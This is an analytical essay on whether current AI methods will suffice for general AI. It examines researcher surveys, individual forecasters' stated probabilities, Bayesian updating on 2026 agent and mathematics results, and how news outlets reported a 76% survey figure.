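Wiblin shortened his timeline to AGI by about a year because of the events of 2026. In January he had thought fully automated AI research would begin to seem plausible in 2029 or 2030, and by July he had moved that to 2028. The poor results on messy tasks were the only evidence that pushed his estimate later. He still considered the mid-2030s a real possibility, partly because nobody had published good evidence of how far reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves performance on other work. If the Andon Labs shops began to compete successfully with shops run by human managers, he would take it as a major sign that AGI was close.

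### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported results from actual work. The agents were helping with AI research, so the results are especially relevant to the possibility that current systems will find whatever is missing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help.

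| Work delegated to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise in the success rate. The rate would have risen even with the same model if researchers had learned to delegate only suitable tasks. But if they had started delegating harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

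The figures also provide a rough check on Ord's original model. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length should square the success rate, giving 21% in October and 5% in March. The actual rates for the longer tasks were higher, at 35% and 13%. This matches Hamilton's analysis, though researchers may have been choosier about which long tasks to delegate.

Success also varied greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, EconoTimes reports, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The second figure doesn't fit a simple division between clean code and messier kinds of work, because serving code is still code and engineers can measure how fast it runs. These tasks may have been longer or harder, and an agent that needed one small correction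 presumably counted as a failure. Even so, agents that could build an app from one instruction needed help with most of these tasks.

Agents were also weak at research judgement. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor judgement from agents. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also describes poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether AI must overcome this bottleneck to speed up its own development.

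AI may not have to choose research directions if people keep doing so while agents do more of the well-defined work. The Rundown AI cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

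The division of labour between people and AI at OpenAI was already changing. Researchers there said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than AI at having ideas.

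## What surveys of researchers asked and found

The estimates described so far come from a few dozen people, most of them well known. Surveys cover hundreds or thousands of researchers, but they usually ask when AI will pass some milestone and very rarely ask whether current methods will be enough. In the best-known exception, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This figure is the share of respondents who were doubtful, and it is compatible with a wide range of probabilities that current methods suffice, although people often treat it as a low probability.

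### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran the survey. Its president, Francesca Rossi, assembled 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field, and the survey was meant to add the views of the society's wider community. It drew 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

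According to the report, the question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The report combines the answers "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to get 76%, and presents this as a sign of doubt about whether current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient.

The 76% may not be a share of all 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). Most percentages in the ethics and safety chapter are exact multiples of 1/160, so about 160 people probably answered those questions. If between 31% and 55% of respondents answered on AGI, the 76% would be about 110 to 200 people. Another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, had answers from 36% of respondents and includes a warning about this self-selection.

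AAAI's members might also be unusually sceptical, since most respondents were academics and the society has always covered logic and planning as well as neural networks. The 24% who did not answer "unlikely" or "very unlikely" could have included every corporate researcher in the sample. But a larger survey from 2023 found that researchers from AAAI's conference and three other venues held similar opinions to those from the two main machine-learning conferences, which is some evidence that AAAI's members are not unusual.

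### Which approaches were current

Most respondents to AAAI's survey had probably heard of OpenAI's o1 and may have seen o3's benchmark scores, but hardly any could have used o3. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, announced o3 in December and released it the following April. AAAI's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, writes that the panel's report was announced at the society's 2025 conference. The report's introduction does not date the survey, but the panel had to choose its topics before it could ask about them, so the survey probably went out no earlier than autumn 2024. Scientific American later wrote that AAAI had asked its members "earlier this year", which would mean after o3's announcement, but the magazine may have been going by the report's date.

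It is also unclear whether respondents counted reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning among "current AI approaches", because each had to decide what "current" meant. The panel knew about the method, since the report's chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events remained weak despite reasoning models. But the respondents answered before the report came out.

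Other documents define current methods differently. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) counted known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", and gave reinforcement learning as an example of a dominant one. By that definition o1 would probably count as current. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, a July 2025 white paper by Jensen, Danks and colleagues, describes the current paradigm as large pretrained models built on deep neural networks. It names six possible successors, including multi-agent AI, where a planner, a coder and a critic might work as a team. Many developers would call such a team ordinary scaffolding around a language model. A researcher who thought AGI would need one could therefore answer that current methods are "unlikely" to suffice under the white paper's definition, but "likely"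 to suffice under the developers'.

The words "scaling up" are also ambiguous. Someone could expect better algorithms and new kinds of training to turn today's models into AGI but still think that scaling alone would fail. That person would give a high estimate on the broad reading but would count among the 76%.

The answers on reasoning suggest that some of the doubters thought current methods lacked symbolic techniques. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Respondents could have held this view and still thought that developers were on the right path if they shared Gary Marcus's view that running Python code makes a model partly symbolic.

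RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI, while 76% thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to work. If the same people answered both questions, some thought neural networks alone were insufficient but did not call scaling unlikely to work. They may have already regarded current approaches as more than neural networks.

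### How news sites changed the question

Several news sites reported the result as a judgment about language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said that 76% had doubts about scaling up large language models. The Decoder's headline also referred to language models, though its article kept the broader phrase "existing AI systems". eWeek's *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* said that 76% of AI researchers "dismiss" AGI as unrealistic with existing transformer-based technologies, a much stronger claim than that it is unlikely. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* kept AAAI's wording.

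The narrower claim about language models is probably true, since anyone who doubts all current approaches should also doubt this one. But it makes the result easier to dismiss, because a reader of Live Science could reply that companies had already moved on from simply enlarging language models. That reply would not address the view of respondents who had counted reinforcement learning and tools as current approaches and still thought they would fall short.

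Live Science also reported that 79% of those who answered a question about perceptions of AI's capabilities thought they did not match reality. Only 36% of the survey's 475 respondents answered that question, so the 79% represents about 135 people.

According to the same article, some respondents cited OpenAI's failure to release GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it that August. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, told Live Science that current approaches are limited because they train large feedforward circuits, in which signals travel once from input to output. In his view, such circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and they still have gaps, which is why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. Reasoning models partly avoid this limit by using text they have already generated as input,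 though Byrnes and his critics disagreed about how much that helps.

### Why 76% does not imply a probability of 24%

It is tempting to subtract 76% from 100% and conclude that researchers gave current methods a 24% chance of reaching AGI. But 76% is the share of people whose estimate fell below some cut-off, and an average probability is a different quantity. If respondent $i$ gives probability $p_i$ and there are $n$ respondents, the average is

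$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The table shows two invented groups of 100 researchers. In each, 76 people answer "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

| Group | Estimate of each of the 76 doubters | Estimate of each of the other 24 | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubters | 35% | 90% | 48% |
| Firm doubters | 5% | 60% | 18% |

A newspaper could run the same headline about both groups, although the first group on average considers success almost as likely as failure.

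A survey by AI Impacts labelled 41–60% an "even chance", so someone using that scale would say "unlikely" at 40% or less. On that scale, AAAI's result is compatible with an average estimate anywhere from about 10% to 54%. The average would be about 10% if the 76% of respondents who doubted success all gave it no chance and the other 24% all gave it a 41% chance. It would be 54% if the doubters all gave it a 40% chance and the others were all certain of it.

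Repeating the question to track opinion would run into the same problem. If the firm doubters moved from 5% to 35%, their group's average would rise from 18% to 41%, but the headline figure would still be 76%. If the mild doubters moved only from 35% to 45%, they would stop answering "unlikely" and the headline figure would fall to zero, although the average would rise by less than eight points.

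### The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks researchers mainly about dates, though it also asks for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on two surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The first ran from June to August 2022 and had 738 respondents. The second, in October 2023, had 2,778, mainly because it covered six venues instead of two.

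One question was about *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what machines could feasibly do, whether or not anyone adopted them.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
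|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2047 forecast, often called the median, comes from an average of respondents' forecasts rather than a median respondent's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This avoids the problem with AAAI's headline, because a respondent who is nearly certain affects the average more than one who leans mildly the same way.

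The definition is demanding because it covers every task, including physical ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the survey's milestone correctly in the summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND. Elsewhere in the review, they define the milestone as doing most professions at least as well as a typical person, but that definition comes from an older survey. They say that language models drafted most of the review and people checked it.

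In the 2023 survey, the wording of the question changed the forecast for high-level machine intelligence by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift from the survey a year earlier. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years in which the chance of it would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers to the first version put a 50% chance 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away.

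Question wording doesn't explain why forecasts became shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because both surveys used both wordings. Even the longer 2023 forecast, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Adding more venues doesn't seem to explain the change either, since respondents from the added venues had similar views.

Respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and it didn't include the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know how much these differences affected the answers. Answers this sensitive to phrasing are poor evidence for any particular year, though they can still show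 which way opinion moved.

### What the change in dates implies about current methods

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The obvious explanation for the larger change is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys. However, the change doesn't show that researchers had come to think language models would be enough to reach high-level machine intelligence.

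Suppose a researcher in 2022 gave current methods a 40% chance of sufficing, with a 70% chance of success by 2047 if they did and 20% if they didn't. The total chance by 2047 is then 40%, by the identity given earlier. After GPT-4, she might raise the first figure to 60%, which brings the total to 50%. Or she might keep it at 40% but expect more money and talent to speed up progress of every kind, and so raise the other two figures to 80% and 30%. That also gives 50%. AI Impacts would have recorded the same answer in both cases.

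Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. If researchers had become much more confident in language models in particular, these forecasts might have changed more, but most of the dates were already close, so they had less room to move.

Respondents expected progress on sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little data, which critics of language models later emphasised. In 2023 they gave at least even odds that within ten years AI would beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. But the question didn't specify whether this would come from existing methods or a new one, so the answers don't show which respondents expected.

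### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute polls experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". The experts disagreed widely about narrower questions. A quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

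The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, covers a milestone closer to AGI. In April and May, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions.

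The assumption makes these dates easy to misread. An expert might see an 80% chance of reaching the milestone this century and give 2050 as the median date if that happens. The expert's overall chance of reaching it by 2050 is then 40%, not 50%.

The 2023 and 2026 surveys asked different people about different milestones, so the difference between 2047 and 2050 doesn't show that researchers revised their estimates. The institute's survey leaves out physical work and assumes success this century. Both should make its date earlier, but it is slightly later. Its experts may be more cautious than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, or the wording may account for the difference.

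A late date does put an upper limit on the sufficiency estimate, just as a very short forecast puts a lower limit on it. Let $F$ be a person's probability of reaching the milestone by some year and $q$ the probability of reaching it by then if current methods suffice. Since success through current methods is only part of $F$,

$$p \leq \frac{F}{q}$$

Suppose the expert who gives a 40% chance by 2050 puts $q$ at 90%, meaning she thinks methods that suffice would be 90% likely to get there by then. She can then give current methods at most a 44% chance of sufficing. If she puts $q$ at 50%, because she thinks mastering every last occupation would be slow even with the right methods, the limit rises to 80%. Without $q$, her forecast doesn't show whether she doubts the methods or expects them to take a long time.

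### The lack of a repeated question

No survey series appears to have asked researchers the same question more than once about whether current methods suffice for general AI, and no 2026 survey seems to have asked about this directly. The main surveys that Sarma and colleagues review ask for the dates or probabilities of milestones. So no before-and-after figures show how GPT-4, reasoning models or the coding agents of late 2025 changed researchers' confidence in current methods.

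In an earlier survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 57% of language-processing researchers agreed that recent research had advanced the field significantly towards AGI, which they could each define for themselves. This result isn't directly comparable with AAAI's, because a researcher could agree that GPT-3 was a significant step and still think that the remaining steps would need something new. The 57% in 2022 and the 76% in 2025 could therefore both be accurate even if no one had changed their mind.

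## Stated probabilities compared

No survey has repeated the question, so a change of mind about current methods is visible only when the same person publishes two estimates, which few people have done. Demis Hassabis gave even odds in January 2026 and again in April. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, gave two consistent figures in 2025. Patel's estimate appears to have dropped by at least ten points, but this depends on a podcast's summary of his view. Most of the people who clearly changed their minds revised a predicted date rather than a probability.

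### The published figures

The table covers estimates of whether current methods will be enough for general AI and leaves out forecasts that give only a date. One figure comes from a forum writer who had briefly worked on the *AI 2027* website. Another comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated Abram Demski about short timelines.

| Who and when | Figure | What counted as success | Reinforcement learning included? | Date attached |
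|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, December 2023 | 70% | Scaling, better algorithms and better hardware reach AGI | Yes | By 2040 |
| Forum writer, spring 2025 | A bit over 50% | The obvious approaches to AGI basically work | Not stated | None |
| Greenblatt, June 2025 | 65% | Language models are the main route to AGI, or to full automation of AI research | Yes | Assumes AGI before 2035 |
| Greenblatt, June 2025 | About 30% | Superintelligence comes basically from scaling language models | Not stated | Unclear |
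| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | Under 4% | What AI companies are already doing leads to AGI | Yes | By 2030 |
| Ruthenis, September 2025 | About 20% | Language models lead to a transformative technology, runaway progress or human extinction | Not stated | None |
| Ruthenis, second half of 2025 | 15% | Language models become generally intelligent | Yes | None |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% | Transformers alone are enough | Not stated | None |
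| Hassabis, April 2026 | About 50% | Existing techniques, with incremental innovation, supply what is missing | Presumably | None |

Some of these people are closer in their views than they appear from the figures. Benson-Tilsen's 4% is an upper limit on the chance that current methods suffice and succeed by 2030. If he thought that methods that suffice had a 25% chance of succeeding by then, he could give current methods up to a 16% chance of sufficing eventually, about the same as Ruthenis.

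Greenblatt and Ruthenis really do disagree. Greenblatt's 65% applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2035, so his overall estimate must satisfy

$$p \geq 0.65 \times P(\text{AGI before 2035})$$

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by 2033, which he counted as success. This implies he gave language models at least a 33% chance. The true figure would be higher, because this one leaves out success after 2035 and cases in which another method merely succeeded first. Greenblatt said he had not thought hard about the 65% and might change it a lot, but he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

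Ruthenis's repeated figures show no revision. In *A Bear Case* (early 2025), Ruthenis expected that no known way of improving AI would reach AGI, but was still watching to see what agents and longer thinking would do. That September, in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was "more sure" than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. Ruthenis gave about a 20% chance that they would transform the world in some other way, or end it, which matches the total in the longer forecast described below. Ruthenis may have grown more confident between the two posts, but *A Bear Case* gave no figure to compare.

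Others described revising their views without giving numbers. One participant in the discussion of *A Bear Case* saw GPT-3.5 in 2022 and could not imagine AI getting much better without reaching superintelligence. Two and a half years later, that participant thought language models were levelling off. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive while developers could still increase spending on compute quickly, and Cotra thought it would more likely come later. One of the participants later revised in the other direction, writing that their forecasts had been consistently too pessimistic because they had allowed for scaling to hit a bottleneck.

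### The exchange between Byrnes and Greenblatt

Greenblatt gave his 65% estimate in a reply to Byrnes, who had argued that AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly once someone found a more efficient method than language models. Byrnes thought that more than 95% of people working on AI safety disagreed with him because they expected language models to scale to superintelligence and he didn't.

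Greenblatt answered that his expectation of gradual progress did not depend much on whether language models would scale to AGI. He based it partly on what he had seen of them, because something similar might lead to AGI and because they suggested how fast later methods would improve. He also thought that compute would be a key driver of progress, so each new ability would be very expensive at first, and that inventors usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one. He gave a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gave about a 10% chance that, before AI could fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

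Byrnes and Greenblatt disagreed about whether language models would suffice and, separately, about how quickly their replacement would improve. A reader could side with Byrnes on one question and Greenblatt on the other, for example by giving language models only a 15% chance of sufficing but expecting their replacement to improve over several years.

Greenblatt also thought that companies' enormous investment in AI favoured gradual progress over a sudden jump by about 2 to 1. People who expected gradual progress had predicted such investment, while people who expected a sudden jump had not. That evidence would cut someone's confidence in a sudden jump from 50% to 33%, but someone who began at 90% would still be at 82%.

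Another participant would have used 2030 or 2032 instead of 2035, because the growth of compute must slow by then and fresh text will be scarce. If language models had not automated AI research by then, this participant would become much more confident that a new paradigm is needed. Few people have said so clearly in advance what would lower their estimate that current methods suffice.

Byrnes gave no probability, and his later remarks suggest that he hasn't changed his mind. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten quotes him as believing that nobody can turn a language model's post-training into real continual learning. Another commenter there had accepted Byrnes's argument and felt reassured by it. They kept their low opinion of language models, but Scott Alexander's post on new paradigms persuaded them that a replacement might arrive within a few years.

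### The debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski

According to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski gave about a 50% chance of AI that rapidly improves itself without limit by 2029, and 60% by 2030. Benson-Tilsen would have disagreed with 15% too, but wouldn't have found that estimate strange. He wanted to know what Demski saw that justified a probability above 50%.

Demski began by judging that GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. Given this trend, he argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that people had written the training text, so the human level is where one might expect progress to stop. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

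He then argued that models could pass that limit by working out everything that follows from what people already know, and by finding patterns nobody had written down. As evidence he cited an experiment in which models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed only that a model can attach a label to ideas it already has. He said children form the idea of a chair largely on their own and learn the word afterwards.

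The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters, had also changed Demski's mind about sample efficiency. Contestants had matched GPT-2 by adjusting the transformer and repeating the text. He concluded that models need so much data partly because developers have had little reason to make them use less. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that GPT-2 is far worse than a person. The contest shows that models can learn from less data, but a method that works at GPT-2's level may not work at GPT-4's. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen said that a model as good as GPT-4, trained on about ten times as many books as a well-read person reads in 50 years, would probably shorten his timelines somewhat, and that seeing models create interesting new concepts would shorten them much more.

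His most useful point is that when language models did something impressive, people concluded that the models were more intelligent than expected, when they should also have concluded that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Demski agreed. In 2016 he had privately given a 50% chance that deep learning was the right paradigm for AGI and, if so, he expected language-based systems to come first. Looking back, he thought his real confidence must have been much lower, because he was surprised when it happened. He had also expected fluent conversation to come with more understanding than it did.

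Demski expected his view to change again if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, partly because spending on compute can't keep growing so fast and partly because the delay would itself count against deep learning. Some invented figures show how large that second effect could be. Suppose he gives current methods a 70% chance of sufficing, with a 70% chance of AGI by 2030 if they do and 5% if they don't. That makes about 50% in total. If 2030 then passes without AGI, his sufficiency estimate should fall to

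$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.95} = 42\%$$

Under the same assumptions, Benson-Tilsen's estimate would hardly move, since he already expects 2030 to pass without AGI whether or not current methods suffice.

### Ruthenis's four scenarios

Ruthenis's forum post with four scenarios contains the fullest published set of probabilities. Ruthenis wrote it after August 2025, since it cites the forecast that Greenblatt revised that month. The probabilities follow from three questions: whether the leading language models are already generally intelligent; if not, whether more development of the same kind will make them so; and if it won't, whether they can still automate the research that improves language models.

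Ruthenis thought the models of 2025 were "sleepwalking", meaning that they respond to a blend of similar problems from their training, never to the actual problem. The evidence was that they kept failing altered versions of well-known riddles. A person can solve these in a minute or two, so a model that could do hours of programming should have solved them easily. Later models usually solved any given riddle but failed others of the same kind. Ruthenis expected these failures, if they ever ended, to end with a sudden jump in ability.

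In the third scenario, the models never become generally intelligent but automate their own improvement. The resulting system might do in hours work that would take a person a thousand years, but be unable to come up with a new idea.

The first two scenarios have probabilities of 5% and 10%, so the estimated probability that current methods suffice is 15%. This estimate uses the broad reading, because Ruthenis counted better data, more reinforcement learning and adjustments to the transformer as development of the same kind. The third scenario adds another 5%, but its systems never become AGI, so the 20% total is the estimated probability that language models will either reach AGI or take over their own development.

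The remaining 80% includes weak versions of the third scenario, in which the models do automate their own improvement but the result is disappointing. Ruthenis declined to stand by the exact numbers. Ruthenis also thought it implausible that the missing ideas would take as long as ten years, so the 80% doesn't imply that AGI is far away.

### What reliable day-long agents would do to the 15%

Each scenario's new probability is its old one multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence under that scenario, divided by the total for all four:

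$$P(S_i \mid E) = \frac{P(S_i)\,P(E \mid S_i)}{\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(E \mid S_j)}$$

$E$ is the event that agents reliably complete a full day's work. The second column gives Ruthenis's probabilities, and the likelihoods are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Probability in 2025 | Likelihood of the evidence | New probability (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already generally intelligent | 5% | 0.9 | 11% |
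| Will become so abruptly | 10% | 0.9 | 22% |
| Fall short but automate their own improvement | 5% | 0.8 | 10% |
| None of these | 80% | 0.3 | 58% |

The estimated probability that current AI methods suffice for general AI rises from 15% to about 33%. Nearly all of that increase depends on the last likelihood, because the fourth scenario starts with so much of the probability.

| Likelihood under the fourth scenario | Chance that language models reach AGI | Chance that they reach AGI or automate their own improvement |
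|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 69% |

Ruthenis's description of the fourth scenario supports both high and low probabilities. In that scenario, language models could automate large parts of software engineering, so a day of well-specified coding should be fairly likely, perhaps 0.6 or more. But they couldn't complete any task both independently and reliably, which would make dependable day-long work of any kind very unlikely.

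The agents of 2026 fit the first passage better. Wiblin reports that they succeed at least half the time on tasks of 12 to 24 hours, but that is far from reliable, and the tasks were mostly tidy software work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 agents will succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided these need few new ideas. It expects 90% reliability only on tasks that would take hours or days. On this evidence, an increase from 15% to about 20% seems easier to defend than one to 33%.

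The second scenario's probability could also be lowered, because Ruthenis thought a sudden awakening became less plausible each time developers built a larger model and it didn't happen. If the day-long agents still fail simple riddles, and this combination has a likelihood of only 0.45 under the second scenario, the estimate rises to 24% instead of 33%, with the other likelihoods unchanged.

### Revisions of dates in early 2026

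Well-known forecasters did react to the agents, but they reported the change as a new date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone covers only programming, and an AI meets it when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, as saying in a personal capacity in March 2026 that events were around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021. He seems to have meant that AI had advanced faster than in about 90% of the futures he had imagined then. He added that there was no longer any strong quantitative indicator that transformative AI was far off, that people were "flying blind", and that forecasts of one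 to four years were consistent with existing trends.

"Consistent with" is a weak claim, since the same trend can be consistent with both 2028 and 2040. Christiano also gave no probability that current methods would suffice, and his percentile doesn't imply one. For example, a forecaster in 2021 could have given current methods a 40% chance of sufficing and progress this fast a 10% chance overall.

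| Chance of progress this fast if methods suffice | Chance if they don't | Overall chance | New sufficiency estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 4% | 10% | 76% |
| 11% | 9.3% | 10% | 44% |

In 2026, both versions of this forecaster could truthfully say that events had landed at the 90th percentile of their forecast, but the first would have become fairly confident that current methods suffice, while the second would have barely changed their mind.

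### The mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis made an exception for formal mathematics, which language models might automate in any of the four scenarios. Given a precisely stated theorem, a model can search for a proof by combining known results, and it can use far more of them at once than a person can. Ruthenis distinguished this from inventing something like category theory or quantum mechanics, which requires new concepts.

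The first major result of the year fits the exception well. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs in a set of points that can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, the model listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until only one was left. All the ideas it needed were already in the literature, but few mathematicians had tried to disprove the conjecture because most believed it, and the method came from a distant branch of mathematics. One person had tried the same approach and given up because it was so laborious. Breadth of knowledge and patience explain most of this success, and Wiblin did not change his timeline in response.

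A proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro is a less clear case. Since a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős, mathematicians working on the problem had always begun by translating it from analysis into probability. The model skipped that step and used an old, standard function from number theory throughout, in a way nobody had thought of. One mathematician compared this to finding a chess opening that people had overlooked because it looked ugly to them.

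Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages. It was written in millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community verified it.

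If the exception covers any precisely stated problem, it covers the Riemann hypothesis, even if the proof contained a brilliant new theory. No result in pure mathematics could then count against Ruthenis's 80%. If the exception covers only proofs that models find by combining what is already known, someone has to examine this proof to tell whether it qualifies. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the first version as unreadable to humans. A version of only 76,000 lines followed within a week, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

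The second reading is better because Ruthenis's reason for the exception was about how models find proofs. Ruthenis said that one would normally expect new concepts, and perhaps whole new fields, from a problem this hard. If mathematicians find those in the proof, the exception doesn't apply.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. If the decisive idea was Alpöge's, the proof is strong evidence that Claude can carry out an enormous plan but weaker evidence that it can think of one.

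Even if the exception applies, the date of the proof is informative, because an event that is possible in every scenario can be more likely to happen early in some of them. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, points out that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035. He also answers the objection that AI had been solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, noting that people had named this particular problem in advance for decades.

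If a proof by November 2026 was twice as likely under each of the first three scenarios as under the fourth, Ruthenis's 15% should rise to 25%. If it was equally likely under all four, the estimate should not change. Multiplying this update by the earlier one for agents would raise the estimate to 46%, but it would count much of the same evidence twice, because better models and more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produced both results.

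Yudkowsky concluded that the methods should work for anything a developer can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. That is close to Ruthenis's third scenario, where the models automate their own improvement without becoming generally intelligent. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky should therefore raise the 20% estimate by more than the 15% estimate.

Benson-Tilsen, Wiblin and Ruthenis had each said what would impress them more than a correct proof. Benson-Tilsen wanted to see models create interesting new concepts, Wiblin wanted a sudden insight that changed how a whole problem was understood, and Ruthenis had not yet seen a model do anything innovative. It would largely satisfy all three if other mathematicians took a concept from Claude's proof and used it on different problems.
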